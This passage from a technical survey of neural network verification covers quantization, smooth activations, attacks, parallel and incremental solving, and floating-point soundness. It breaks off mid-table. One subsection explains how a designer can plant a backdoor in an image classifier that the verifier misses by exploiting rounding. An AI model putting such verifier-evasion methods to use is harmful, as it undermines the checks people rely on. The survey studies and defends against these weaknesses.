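Most deployed low-precision networks use more than one bit per number. Quantization replaces a trained network's real numbers with small integers, often 8 bits wide, because integer arithmetic is fast and uses little power. With F fractional bits, the network stores a number a as an integer close to 2ᶠa. After each weighted sum, it drops the extra fractional digits and clamps the result between zero and a fixed maximum. The rounding replaces every sloped part of the network's function with a series of flat steps.

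Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner, in *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?*, showed that proving a property for the real-valued network does not guarantee that the property holds for its quantized version. In their example, rounding to the nearest value turns 5/16 into 1/2 with one fractional bit, 1/4 with two and 3/8 with three. A property that requires this number to exceed 1/4 therefore holds for the real-valued network, fails with two fractional bits and holds with one or three.

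They also built a small network with four hidden neurons. At one input, it is robust with one or three fractional bits but not with two. At another input, only the two-bit version is robust. So neither a proof nor a counterexample necessarily carries over to the same network with more or fewer bits. Floating-point rounding raises a similar problem on a smaller scale, which a later section discusses.

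### Bit-vector encodings

Giacobbe and colleagues therefore verified the integer computation itself, using an SMT solver for bit-vectors, which are numbers with a fixed count of binary digits. The theory includes the operations of ordinary processors, such as addition, multiplication, shifts and comparison. One neuron takes three formulas:

1. Multiply the inputs by the integer weights and add the products.
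2. Shift the sum right by F bits, which discards the extra fractional digits, and add the bias.
3. Return 0 if the result is negative, the maximum if it is too large, and the result itself otherwise.

If quick search methods fail, the solver translates each operation into a Boolean circuit and runs a SAT solver on the whole formula. The circuits can be large. Multiplying two k-bit numbers gives up to 2k bits, and summing n such products requires about log₂ n + 1 more bits. A neuron with 784 inputs therefore needs a 27-bit sum if its inputs and weights are 8 bits each.

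Small choices in the encoding greatly affect solving time. Giacobbe and colleagues added the products in pairs, then added those sums in pairs, and so on, instead of adding one product at a time. With this balanced layout, the solver Boolector found every attack on a digit classifier with 890 neurons (presumably including its 784 inputs) within 16 hours, with a median of 3 hours and 41 minutes. With the usual layout, it timed out on every query above 6 bits. *Neural Model Checking* (2024) reports that negative numbers slowed another solver, Bitwuzla, and that rewriting each weighted sum to leave only one subtraction made the checks faster.

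The encoding works for other properties too. For a network that predicts students' mathematics grades, Giacobbe and colleagues computed the largest gap in predicted grades between two students who differ only in gender. The gap was already substantial and grew as they reduced the number of bits.

### Are quantized networks harder in theory?

Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020) proved in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* that verifying quantized networks is PSPACE-hard. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. It includes all of NP, and most computer scientists believe it is larger.

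The proof translates logical formulas that contain "for every" and "there exists" into networks. For example, in "for every p there is a q that differs from p", p can be 0 or 1, so the network uses two-bit numbers, with one position for each value of p. The part of the network for p always outputs 01, which lists both values. The part for q can output any two bits, one answer for each value of p. The output condition requires the two numbers to differ in every position, and q = 10 satisfies it, so the statement is true. For "there is a q that differs from every p", q must have the same bit in both positions. Neither 00 nor 11 differs from 01 in both positions, so this statement is false.

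With k "for every" variables, the numbers are 2ᵏ bits wide. The query stays short because this width is written in binary, which takes only about k digits. The result therefore depends on enormous numbers and on properties that compare them bit by bit. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that such properties go beyond the linear inequalities most users need. For a network with 8-bit inputs, a counterexample is short and easy to check, so the problem is still in NP, and the theorem is weak evidence about the networks people deploy.

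Their experiments suggest that better encodings explain much of the practical difficulty. They computed interval bounds first and used them to simplify the formula in three ways. They removed clamping cases that could never occur, gave each number only as many bits as it needed, and reused multiplications (6x is 3x shifted left by one bit). They tested this on a 6-bit digit classifier with hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons, with between 96 and 99 queries at each attack radius:

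| Attack radius | Earlier encoding | Simplified encoding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92 solved | 99 solved |
| 2 | 20 | 94 |
| 3 | 2 | 71 |
| 4 | 1 | 54 |

Nearly all of the gain came from removing impossible clamping cases, which is the quantized counterpart of finding stable ReLUs. Without that step, the total fell from 318 queries to 88, while leaving out either of the other two steps lowered the total by at most three.

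### Smooth functions and completeness up to a tolerance

Splitting a ReLU at zero leaves two straight lines. The sigmoid (1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)), the similar tanh, and the GeLU (a smoothed ReLU common in transformers) stay curved however many times the verifier splits them. Splitting still tightens the relaxation, but some error always remains.

A simple case shows the consequence. Suppose two neurons both compute x² from the same input x in [−1, 1], and y is the first output minus the second. Then y is always 0. A verifier that relaxes each neuron separately over a range [l, u] bounds the first from above by the line through its endpoints, (l + u)x − lu. It bounds the second from below by a tangent, and the best choice, at the midpoint, is (l + u)x − (l + u)²/4. Subtracting gives y ≤ (u − l)²/4:

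| Equal pieces | Upper bound on y |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.0625 |
| 16 | 0.0039 |

The verifier proves y ≤ 0.01 with 16 pieces, but it cannot prove y ≤ 0 with any number of pieces. Splitting on ReLUs avoids this problem in a ReLU network, but smooth networks have no comparable split.

Here, a verifier can guarantee completeness only up to a tolerance δ. If its relaxations become exact as the ranges shrink, then after finitely many splits it either proves y ≤ c or finds an input with y > c − δ. That input may be a real counterexample or only close to one. In the example, with c = 0, the verifier would return an input where y = 0. Tool descriptions reflect this limit. According to Kaulen and colleagues, PyRAT supports sigmoid and softmax but is complete only for ReLU networks.

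Other methods fix the tolerance in advance. For networks that control physical systems, *Closing the Loop* bounds the nonlinear equations of motion above and below with piecewise-linear surfaces on a grid. Branch-and-bound can recover these surfaces exactly by splitting along the grid lines, but only a finer grid narrows the gap between them and the true equations.

Whether an algorithm can verify a network exactly depends on the functions the network uses. For products and squares, such an algorithm exists in principle, because Alfred Tarski found a procedure that decides every statement about polynomials over the real numbers. Tarski also asked whether such a procedure exists when the exponential function is included. In 2023, when this question was still open, Isac and colleagues proved that exact verification with activations such as sigmoid and tanh is decidable if and only if the answer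 is yes.

### GenBaB: bounding curved functions and products

In practice, the aim is to make the error small enough with few splits. CROWN-style bound propagation works for any function that the verifier can enclose between two lines. In *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (2024), Shi, Jin and colleagues added branching for such functions to α,β-CROWN and called the method GenBaB.

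For a GeLU whose input can be positive or negative, the upper line joins the two endpoints and the lower line is a tangent. The verifier tunes the point of contact by gradient steps, just as it tunes the slope α for a ReLU. For a product xy, with x between lₓ and uₓ and y between l_y and u_y, the lower limit is a flat surface. Two choices are valid:

xy ≥ l_y·x + lₓ·y − lₓl_y, xy ≥ u_y·x + uₓ·y − uₓu_y.

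When x lies in [lₓ, uₓ] and y lies in [l_y, u_y], the product xy has two linear lower bounds. Expanding (x − lₓ)(y − l_y) ≥ 0 gives xy ≥ l_y x + lₓ y − lₓ l_y, and expanding (uₓ − x)(u_y − y) ≥ 0 gives xy ≥ u_y x + uₓ y − uₓ u_y. Any weighted average of the two is also a valid bound, so the verifier tunes the weight. The upper bounds work the same way.

A verifier can skip a softmax at the end of a classifier by comparing the scores directly. In a transformer, however, softmax also produces attention weights that multiply other values inside the network. The verifier therefore breaks softmax down into exponentials, a sum and a division, and bounds each one, which can be looser than bounding softmax as a whole. On the largest of three attention networks from Wei and colleagues, their dedicated softmax bounds verified 206 of 500 images, while α,β-CROWN without branching verified 176. Adding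 branching with GenBaB raised α,β-CROWN's total to 232.

### Choosing the neuron and the split point

A ReLU has one natural split point, at zero, but a curved function can be split anywhere in its input range. The midpoint is often a poor choice. Even for a ReLU with inputs from −1 to 3, splitting at the midpoint, 1, would leave the bend at zero inside one half. GenBaB picks the point that minimises the total area between the upper and lower linear bounds on both sides.

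Solving this problem for every split would take too long, so GenBaB solves it once per network and stores the answers in a lookup table. For a function with one input, the table covers limits l and u between −5 and 5 in steps of 0.01. During the search, the verifier looks up the nearest pair of limits, and if the table has no valid entry, it splits in the middle. Building the table for an activation function took one to two minutes, and storing it took 4 MB. A product has four limits, so even with steps of 0.1 its table has about 10⁸ entries and takes up 800 MB. An imprecise entry can slow the search, but the proof remains valid whichever split point is used.

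GenBaB chooses a neuron by estimating the bound that each possible split would give. It first calculates how the new lines would change the neuron's coefficient in the output bound. BaBSR, the ReLU rule from an earlier section, ignores how the neuron depends on the network's inputs at the next step. GenBaB includes this dependence by substituting the neuron's stored linear formula in the inputs and evaluating the result over the input box. This avoids a full backward pass for every candidate split.

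Shi and colleagues tested each part on CIFAR-10 classifiers with four layers of 100 neurons and a radius of 1/255. They removed images that CROWN could verify immediately or that an attack could break, and kept 100 for each network. The table gives the number verified within 300 seconds:

| Activation | No branching | BaBSR rule, middle split | New neuron rule, middle split | Full GenBaB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
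| Sigmoid | 28 | 34 | 57 | 58 |
| Tanh | 25 | 34 | 48 | 49 |
| Sine | 4 | 9 | 56 | 60 |
| GeLU | 44 | 64 | 74 | 82 |

The neuron rule accounts for most of the improvement, while the lookup table helps mainly with sine and GeLU. On a GeLU network with 500 neurons per layer, full GenBaB and the BaBSR rule each verified 39 images. Branching also helps little when the first bounds are very loose. On a sigmoid digit classifier with nine layers, GenBaB verified 62 images with or without branching.

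### Vision transformers and power grids

The vision transformers in the tests were small, with one or two layers and three or six attention heads. They contain ReLUs as well as products, divisions, squares, square roots and exponentials, so Shi and colleagues could also measure what happens when the verifier splits only on the ReLUs:

| Network | Queries left after filtering | No branching | ReLU splits only | GenBaB |
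|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, 3 heads | 67 | 1 | 47 | 49 |
| 1 layer, 6 heads | 92 | 3 | 70 | 72 |
| 2 layers, 3 heads | 72 | 11 | 63 | 65 |
| 2 layers, 6 heads | 69 | 7 | 55 | 56 |

DeepT, a verifier specialised for transformers that does not branch, verified at most one image per network. The method verified more because it branches, but nearly all of that gain came from splitting on ReLUs. Splitting on the other functions added only one or two images per network, so these results are little evidence of how well the method would work on a transformer without ReLUs.

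Curved functions mattered more in a benchmark from power engineering. A network receives the electricity demand and proposes how much each power plant should generate. The property requires this plan to satisfy physical constraints, such as the balance between generation and demand, which involve sines, products and squares. GenBaB adds these constraints to the network as extra layers and bounds everything together. An attack found a counterexample for one of the 23 queries, and GenBaB proved the other 22. The verifier proved 16 without branching. When it split only ReLUs, it proved 18 with α,β-CROWN's standard branching rule and 21 with GenBaB's rule.

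## Finding counterexamples, parallel solving and reusing earlier results

A verifier's running time depends on more than its bounds and branching rules. If a quick attack finds a counterexample, the verifier can skip the search. Otherwise, it can split the search across many processors or reuse results from an earlier search.

### Attacking before proving

The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). To look for a violation of y ≤ c, it starts from random allowed input values and computes the gradient of y, which is how fast y changes with each input. It moves each input a small step in the direction that raises y, resets any input that has left its range to the nearest limit, and repeats.

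The property y ≤ 1.5 is false for the small network y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2). If a gradient attack starts at (0.2, 0.1), both ReLUs are active and y = 2x1, so the attack changes only x1. With steps of 0.25, x1 goes from 0.2 to 0.45, 0.7 and then 0.95. At that last point y = 1.9, which violates the property, so the query is sat. If the attack starts at (−0.6, 0.1) instead, both ReLUs are inactive, so the gradient is zero and the attack never moves.

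A quarter of the input square has this problem, so the chance that ten random starts all fail is about one in a million. For a large network, nobody knows the corresponding probability. The attack can also stop at a local maximum below c, so even many failed attempts don't prove that there is no counterexample.

Attacks are still worth running first because they take little time. Li and colleagues measured an average of 0.002 seconds for the PGD attack on CIFAR-10 images. VNN-COMP also gives the same 10 points for a counterexample as for a proof, according to Ladner and colleagues.

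A verifier can keep running adversarial attacks during branch-and-bound. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023) describes one that runs 40 steps of PGD before branch-and-bound. During the search, it tests the inputs at which its relaxed bounds reach their extreme values. It also repeats a second attack with random settings, stopping early if success looks unlikely.

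### BaB-Attack: searching activation patterns

For some queries, attacks find no counterexample and verifiers find no proof. *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduces BaB-Attack for these cases. It searches over activation patterns instead of following gradients in the input space.

A verifier usually expands the case with the loosest bound first, which produces a wide, shallow tree. BaB-Attack uses beam search to go deep quickly. It expands the tree by several levels, bounds all the new cases on a GPU, and keeps a fixed number of them. It chooses these at random, favouring cases with loose bounds, and discards any already proved safe. After it has fixed many ReLUs, a MILP solver searches what remains of the most promising cases.

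BaB-Attack also uses near misses, which are inputs that almost change the classification. If a ReLU has the same state for, say, 90% of them, the attack fixes that state, which gives the MILP solver a smaller problem. It also searches around individual near misses by fixing most ReLUs to their states at that input and freeing only those whose states often differ across the near misses.

Zhang and colleagues took 10,000 test images for each network and kept those that several strong attacks could not break and α,β-CROWN could not verify. Two of the attacks used 1,000 steps and 500 restarts. The table compares BaB-Attack with a MILP solver on the remaining images, with a limit of one hour each. Average times exclude timeouts.

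| Network | Unresolved images | Broken by MILP | Broken by BaB-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST A | 47 | 20 (66 s) | 20 (36 s) |
| MNIST B | 616 | 20 (2,210 s) | 32 (167 s) |
| CIFAR-10 C | 151 | 3 (989 s) | 3 (55 s) |
| CIFAR-10 D | 265 | 1 (867 s) | 1 (96 s) |
| CIFAR-10 E | 914 | 3 (1,852 s) | 6 (108 s) |
| CIFAR-10 F | 1,207 | 9 (938 s) | 26 (66 s) |

The best of six other attacks found counterexamples for only 7 of these images. On MNIST B, beam search alone found counterexamples for 6 images, and adding the search around near misses raised this to 31. Even so, BaB-Attack found counterexamples for only 88 of the 3,200 images in total. The rest remained unresolved, because beam search discards cases without proving them safe. Zhang presented the method as part of α,β-CROWN, where such an attack can run alongside the search for a proof.

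### E-Globe: closing in from both sides

*E-Globe*, the February 2026 method that writes each ReLU input as p − q, searches the allowed inputs for the smallest margin, where the margin is the correct class's score minus a rival's. Every solution of its nonlinear program corresponds to a real input, so the solution's margin is an upper bound on the minimum, and if it is negative, the input is a counterexample. β-CROWN provides lower bounds, and a positive lower bound proves that the rival never outscores the correct class on the allowed inputs.

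Li and colleagues compared these upper bounds with PGD's on 100 CIFAR-10 images. "Error" is the average distance from the true minimum:

| Radius | PGD, images with a bound | PGD, error | E-Globe, images with a bound | E-Globe, error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 21% | 0.17 | 100% | 0.0005 |
| 0.03 | 42% | 0.204 | 100% | 0.003 |

The percentages understate PGD's performance because Li and colleagues counted it as giving a bound only when it found a counterexample, although every input it tries gives a valid upper bound. E-Globe's 100% does not mean that it found a counterexample for every image. The errors are stronger evidence, and they show that the nonlinear program usually came very close to the worst input.

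It is slower than PGD but can be much faster than MILP. On ten MNIST images with a radius of 0.1, it took an average of 1.4 seconds, compared with 161 seconds for MILP. On CIFAR-10, MILP was typically about 100 times slower once a query had more than about 120 binary variables. MILP can be faster when there are few binary variables.

E-Globe occasionally re-solves the nonlinear program as the search splits cases. Each split changes only a few constraints, so the solver can start from the previous solution, which made it two to five times faster on one example. E-Globe also uses the solution's activation pattern to guide branching, since the worst input often lies near that solution.

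The search stops when the two bounds are within a chosen tolerance. If one is negative and the other positive at that point, the query stays undecided, so Li and colleagues classify E-Globe as formally incomplete. They tested the combined search mainly on one hard image, which is little evidence for its overall speed. Their pseudocode also seems to contain a mistake, because it updates the overall lower bound by taking a maximum, while a sound verifier has to take the lowest bound over all open cases.

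### Dividing a query among processors

Branch-and-bound cases are independent, so separate processors can work on them. Wu, Ozdemir and colleagues (2020), in *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks*, describe how Marabou does this with an algorithm called split-and-conquer:

1. Divide the query into one part per processor and give each part a time limit. In their tests, the first limit was 30 seconds for a network with 300 neurons.
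2. If any part is sat, stop and return sat.
3. If a part runs out of time, divide it into four and put the new parts in the queue with a limit 1.5 times as long.
4. Return unsat when every part is unsat.

The verdict is correct as long as the parts cover the whole query and the solver is correct on each part. Work on a part that times out is mostly wasted, but with four-way division fewer than a quarter of the solver calls can time out on an unsat query, because each timeout creates four new calls. Timeouts can take up a larger share of the running time, since each one uses its full time limit.

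Parallel solving gives less speedup when a query is split into parts that take unequal time. Wu and colleagues compare a split whose halves take 10 and 300 seconds with one whose halves take 150 and 160. The total work is the same, but two processors need 300 seconds for the first split and 160 for the second. In practice, one or both halves may take as long as the original query.

Marabou can divide either input ranges or ReLU states. To find a balanced ReLU split, it computes each unstable neuron's polarity,

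(l + u)/(u − l),

which lies between −1 and 1. A neuron with limits −1 and 9 has a polarity of 0.8, so its inactive half is probably much easier than its active half. Marabou picks a neuron with polarity near zero, and only from the early layers, where a split affects more of the network. Before dividing the query, it can also test each ReLU for two seconds to find states that are impossible.

The table shows how many queries Marabou solved within an hour. For the last column, Marabou also used the two-second tests and a rule for which ReLU state to try first, with the better type of split for each benchmark.

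| Benchmark | Queries | One core | Eight cores, input splits | Eight cores, ReLU splits | Eight cores, all techniques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 180 | 141 | 175 | 170 | 176 |
| Aircraft taxiing images | 200 | 175 | 144 | 181 | 184 |
| MNIST | 300 | 151 | 97 | 203 | 214 |

On both image benchmarks, eight cores with input splitting solved fewer queries than one core. Halving one pixel's range hardly makes the query easier, so the cores repeat almost the same work. Wu and colleagues explain that Marabou 2.0 therefore splits inputs by default only when there are at most ten inputs.

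The speedup also depended on whether queries were sat or unsat. On the taxiing images, one core took 4,591 seconds for 34 sat queries, while eight cores with ReLU splits took 433 seconds for the same number. The speedup can exceed eightfold because the search stops as soon as one core finds a counterexample. For unsat queries, the total time fell only from 33,909 to 23,079 seconds, although the eight cores solved six more queries.

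Wu and colleagues ran five hard unsat ACAS Xu queries on a cloud service with many more processors. The running time kept falling in proportion as they added workers, up to more than 100, and levelled off only when a query took a few minutes. These networks have five inputs, so the result may not carry over to image classifiers.

Marabou 2.0 can also give every processor the whole query with a different random seed. This avoids splitting the query into uneven parts and makes use of the randomness in DeepSoI, but the processors may duplicate one another's work.

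### Reusing a search tree after the network changes

Developers often change a network after verifying it, for example by retraining it or rounding its weights. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) introduced IVAN, a tool that verifies the changed network starting from the old network's search tree.

Suppose the small network's first output weight changes from 1 to 1.1, so that

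y = 1.1·ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2).

The old proof of y ≤ 2.5 bounded five cases and ended with three: ReLU 1 inactive, only ReLU 1 active, and both active. These three cover every input whatever the weights are, so IVAN starts with them and recomputes their bounds, which are now 2, 2.2 and 2.2. This proves the property with three bounds instead of five.

IVAN must recompute the bounds to be sound. If the weight were 1.3, the input (1, 1) would give y = 2.6 and violate the property. If a bound is too loose to prove the property, IVAN splits that case further, so the method stays complete.

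Ugare and colleagues also prove that if only the last layer changes, the old tree needs no further splits as long as the change stays within a limit. For a single output, the limit is the slack in the old proof divided by the largest possible length of the last hidden layer's output vector. In this example, the slack is 0.5 and the largest length is 2, so the limit is 0.25. A weight of 1.25 gives y = 2.5 at (1, 1), so the limit is exact here.

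Before reusing the old tree, IVAN also removes splits that barely tightened the bound, keeping the later splits from one of each removed split's two branches. When new splits are necessary, it favours ReLUs that worked well before. On one query, this reduced bound computations from 345 to 14 and the time from 75.5 to 1.7 seconds.

The table gives the overall speedup after rounding the weights to 16 or 8 bits. "Tree only" means reusing the old tree unchanged.

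| Network | 16 bits, tree only | 16 bits, IVAN | 8 bits, tree only | 8 bits, IVAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 2.51 | 4.43 | 1.07 | 2.02 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 1.62 | 3.09 | 1.27 | 1.71 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 1.02 | 2.52 | 1.08 | 1.78 |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 1.43 | 1.87 | 0.75 | 1.53 |
| CIFAR-10, deep | 1.64 | 3.21 | 1.15 | 1.25 |

Reuse helps less when the network changes more, and an unmodified tree can slow the verifier down because it contains splits that the new network doesn't need. IVAN also made easy queries slightly slower. The baseline for these image networks used linear programs on a CPU, so the speedups may not apply to GPU verifiers.

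The two networks must have the same ReLUs in the same places, so pruning can set weights to zero but can't remove whole neurons. Ugare and colleagues treat quantization only as a change in the weights, so their proofs, unlike those that use a bit-vector encoding, don't cover the rounding of intermediate results.

### Sharing conflicts between queries

When the network stays the same and only the property changes, a verifier can reuse facts it has proved as well as splits. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) store the combinations of ReLU states that Marabou has ruled out. A later query can reuse them if its allowed inputs and its unsafe outputs are both subsets of the earlier query's, because narrowing either set cannot make an impossible combination possible.

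In the small network, no input that leaves ReLU 1 inactive can satisfy the query y > 2.5. This conflict also holds for y > 3 or a smaller input box, but not for y > 1.5, because at (1, −1) ReLU 1 outputs zero and y = 2. A solver cannot reuse the conflict for a retrained network, because it depends on the old weights.

One use is finding the largest radius at which a classification is robust. If a query at radius 0.1 is satisfiable or times out, its conflicts remain valid at 0.05, but conflicts from a smaller radius can't be reused at a larger one. During the later search, a SAT solver applies the inherited conflicts as ordinary learned clauses. Elsaleh and colleagues measured speedups of up to 1.9 times across three tasks, which also included input splitting and finding small sets of features that are enough to determine a classification.

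### Proving a network in parts

A network may be too large for the verifier's memory, even if the property is easy to prove. Duong, Shriver and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, cut such networks into parts with a tool called CoVeNN. For two parts, f₁ followed by f₂, it needs a set I for which a verifier can prove two statements:

x ∈ X ⇒ f₁(x) ∈ I, h ∈ I ⇒ f₂(h) ∈ Y.

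The set I acts as a contract that the first part guarantees and the second part assumes. Together, the two statements prove the property for the whole network. If the second statement fails, however, the violation may come from a value in I that the first part never produces, so CoVeNN returns only "unsat" or "unknown".

CoVeNN's contracts are boxes, with a lower and an upper limit for each neuron at the cut. Boxes can lose precision, as happens when the small network is cut just after its ReLUs. Each ReLU's output ranges from 0 to 2, so even the tightest box allows both outputs to be 2. That box gives only y ≤ 4, so no box at this cut can prove y ≤ 2.5.

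To find a useful box, CoVeNN starts with loose guaranteed limits and samples the values that the first part produces. It then proposes limits between the two, but the final contract includes only limits that the verifier has proved. In one example, the guaranteed range is −5 to 5 and the sampled range is −2 to 2, so CoVeNN tries −3 to 3. The verifier can prove only −4 to 4, so CoVeNN uses that range as the contract.

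*Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* reports tests of CoVeNN on 140 robustness queries, using a GPU with 24 GB of memory. The networks were image classifiers (ResNets) and autoencoders, which reconstruct their input. CoVeNN proved 95 properties with NeuralSAT as its underlying verifier, compared with 14 for NeuralSAT alone. It proved 59 with α,β-CROWN, compared with 11 for α,β-CROWN alone. Without the step that tightens contracts, CoVeNN with NeuralSAT proved 45.

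The largest classifier has 110 convolutional layers and about a million neurons. CoVeNN split it into three parts and proved 13 of 20 properties, while neither verifier alone could prove any. The network has only 706,000 parameters, far fewer than some classifiers that α,β-CROWN has verified whole, so parameter count alone does not reliably predict memory use. CoVeNN did not split the smallest ResNet and proved 11 properties, the same number as NeuralSAT alone.

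## When a verdict can be trusted: rounding errors, bugs and proofs

A soundness proof for a verifier applies to an algorithm that computes with exact real numbers. The program that implements the algorithm rounds its results and may contain bugs, and the deployed network also rounds. Any of these can make an unsat verdict wrong.

### Why the order of addition matters

Computers usually store real numbers in floating-point form, with about 7 significant digits in single precision and 16 in double precision. They round after every operation, so a sum can depend on the order of its terms. Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, give an example in double precision:

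(10²⁰ + 2020) − 10²⁰ = 0, but (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) + 2020 = 2020.

A large network adds up millions of products, and different software libraries and processors add them in different orders. The same weights therefore give slightly different functions on different machines, and none of these is exactly the function a verifier analyses.

### Counterexamples to proved properties

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, looked for inputs where this difference changes the classification. They used MIPVerify, the MILP verifier that Tjeng and colleagues built, and two small image classifiers. For each image, they did the following:

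1. Darken the image until MIPVerify only just proves it robust, so that a further brightness change of less than 10⁻⁷ would lose the proof.
2. Use MIPVerify to find an allowed input at which the correct class has almost the smallest possible lead.
3. Change pixels at random by up to 2 × 10⁻⁷, keeping changes that reduce the lead as the deployed program computes it, until the classification flips.

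They tested 32 images per classifier on five implementations of convolution, which made 320 cases. The search found a counterexample in 82 of them, 16 on MNIST and 66 on CIFAR-10. Winograd convolution, a fast method with larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the 82.

Jia and Rinard chose the brightness so that the property had almost no slack. Few ordinary images are that close to the threshold, so their result does not imply that a quarter of robustness proofs are wrong. But an attacker who can choose the inputs can look for images that are.

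Looser bounds gave some protection. The incomplete verifier CROWN proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but for none of the darkened ones. Jia and Rinard got a wrong verdict from CROWN too, but they had to design a network for the purpose. That network's winning class leads by only 10⁻⁷ in exact arithmetic, so rounding errors can reverse the result.

### A backdoor that the verifier misses

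Zombori and colleagues also assumed that the attacker designs the network. Their network contains a neuron that computes ω − ω + 1 for some inputs, where ω is larger than 2⁵³ (about 9 × 10¹⁵). A program gets 1 if it adds the 1 last, but 0 if it adds the 1 earlier, because the 1 is lost to rounding. The attacker can make the deployed network add the 1 last, but cannot control the order inside a MILP solver. In tests with three solvers, MIPVerify returned unsat every time, although counterexamples existed.

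The researchers then used this neuron to switch on a backdoor in a digit classifier. If the top-left pixel is brighter than 0.05, the network shifts its answer by one, so that a 3 becomes a 4. Triggering the backdoor takes a smaller change than the allowed radius of 0.1, so the true error rate under attack is 100%. MIPVerify reported 4.38%, the same as for the original classifier. A weight of 10¹⁷ would look suspicious, but the attacker can replace it with a product of ordinary-looking weights spread over 20 or 50 layers.

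As a simple defence, Zombori and colleagues suggest changing every weight at random by up to one part in a billion. This left the classifier's accuracy unchanged but stopped the two large terms from cancelling. About half of these changes turn the backdoor off permanently. When the backdoor still worked, MIPVerify detected it on 98.3% of the test images. The defence is specific to this construction, and the researchers expect other numerical attacks to be possible. An attacker can also hide behaviour that appears only in one deployment environment, which misleads even verifiers whose bounds are sound for the exact network.

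### What it costs to close the gap

The response that needs the least extra computation is a safety margin, for example verifying a radius of 0.1 but claiming only 0.09999. It adds almost no computation, but Jia and Rinard stress that it guarantees nothing. An attacker may be able to scale the network's scores so that rounding errors exceed any fixed margin.

Directed rounding does give a guarantee, because the verifier rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. Suppose it keeps three digits and the exact upper bound on y is 2.504. Rounding to the nearest value gives 2.50, which would wrongly prove y ≤ 2.5, while rounding up gives 2.51. Directed rounding makes the bounds slightly looser, so a property with almost no slack may stay undecided.

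The bounds must also cover the deployed network's rounding errors, which depend on its implementation. Switching to Winograd convolution or to 16-bit numbers can invalidate the proof. A parallel processor may add the same terms in a different order on each run, in which case the proof must cover every possible order. Kaulen and colleagues report that PyRAT, one of the competition tools, is described as sound for floating-point arithmetic.

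A verifier could instead compute with exact fractions. This would remove its own rounding errors, but Jia and Rinard expect it to be too slow for large networks. The result would also apply only to a network that computes exactly, and they knew of no deep-learning library that supports exact arithmetic.

Another option is to verify the arithmetic that the deployed network uses. This is practical for quantized networks, because the bit-vector methods described earlier model their integer operations exactly. However, the queries are harder to solve, and quantized networks are often less accurate. Jia and Rinard also suggest restricting weights and neuron values so that every exact sum is a multiple of a fixed step, such as 0.01. If the rounding error is always below 0.005, the program can recover the exact sum by rounding to the nearest multiple of 0.01.

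### Planting counterexamples to find bugs

Bugs can cause much larger errors than rounding, and they are hard to notice when nobody knows the correct verdict. At VNN-COMP 2023, Marabou returned unsat for every query in a vision-transformer benchmark, and no other tool found a counterexample. The organisers later found that these verdicts were unsound because of a problem with an external solver.

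The SAT ReLU benchmark avoids this difficulty by encoding formulas with known verdicts. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) do something similar with trained networks in *SoundnessBench*. They pick a random point near the edge of the allowed region and train the network to misclassify it by a small margin, while training it to resist attacks elsewhere in the region. They then run strong attacks, including one with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each, and discard every planted counterexample in a region where these attacks succeed.

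This left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 small networks. The attacks probably miss them because they lie so close to correctly classified inputs. In two networks the researchers examined, the average distance was less than 0.001, compared with radii of 0.5 and 0.2. The full benchmark also contains queries without planted counterexamples, so developers cannot assume that every verdict should be sat. In the VNN-COMP 2025 version, however, every query is sat, so any unsat verdict indicates a bug.

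The tests exposed wrong unsat verdicts from three verifiers:

| Verifier | Type of network | Hidden counterexamples | Wrong unsat verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting neurons | average pooling | 20 | 10 |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting inputs | average pooling | 20 | 7 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting neurons | average pooling | 20 | 10 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting inputs | average pooling | 20 | 4 |
| Marabou, 2023 version | tanh | 18 | 10 |
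| Marabou, 2023 version | vision transformer | 20 | 19 |

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT had the same bug because both compute bounds with the library auto_LiRPA. An average-pooling layer slides a window across an image. The library assumed that the window always moves by its own width, and gave wrong bounds without any warning when it did not. Its developers have since fixed the bug. Agreement between two verifiers is therefore weaker evidence if they share code.

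The cause of Marabou's errors is unknown, but its developers suspect the connection to Gurobi. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou gave no wrong unsat verdicts, but neither could run the vision transformers. The absence of wrong verdicts in a test is evidence only about the kinds of network tested.

According to Ladner and colleagues, the verifier ACT looks for bugs by running the network on sample inputs and comparing the neuron values with its own bounds. If a neuron's bounds are 0 and 2 and a run gives 2.3, the bounds are wrong, whether or not the property holds.

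### How VNN-COMP checks counterexamples

When tools disagree at VNN-COMP, the organisers run the network on the counterexample and accept the sat verdict only if the counterexample is valid. Rounding errors make it harder to define which counterexamples are valid.

Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that violated the constraints by up to a small tolerance, which changes the query. For example, the network y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2) satisfies y ≤ 2 for inputs in [−1, 1]. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, however, the input (1.00005, 0) would be allowed, and it gives y = 2.0001. One tool could prove the property and another could return this counterexample, and both verdicts would count as correct.

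In 2026, the organisers required the input to satisfy its constraints exactly. They computed the output with a fixed version of the program ONNX Runtime on a CPU, then sorted the counterexamples:

| Output of the reference run | Classification | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| violates the property exactly | correct | full points, and contradicting unsat verdicts are wrong |
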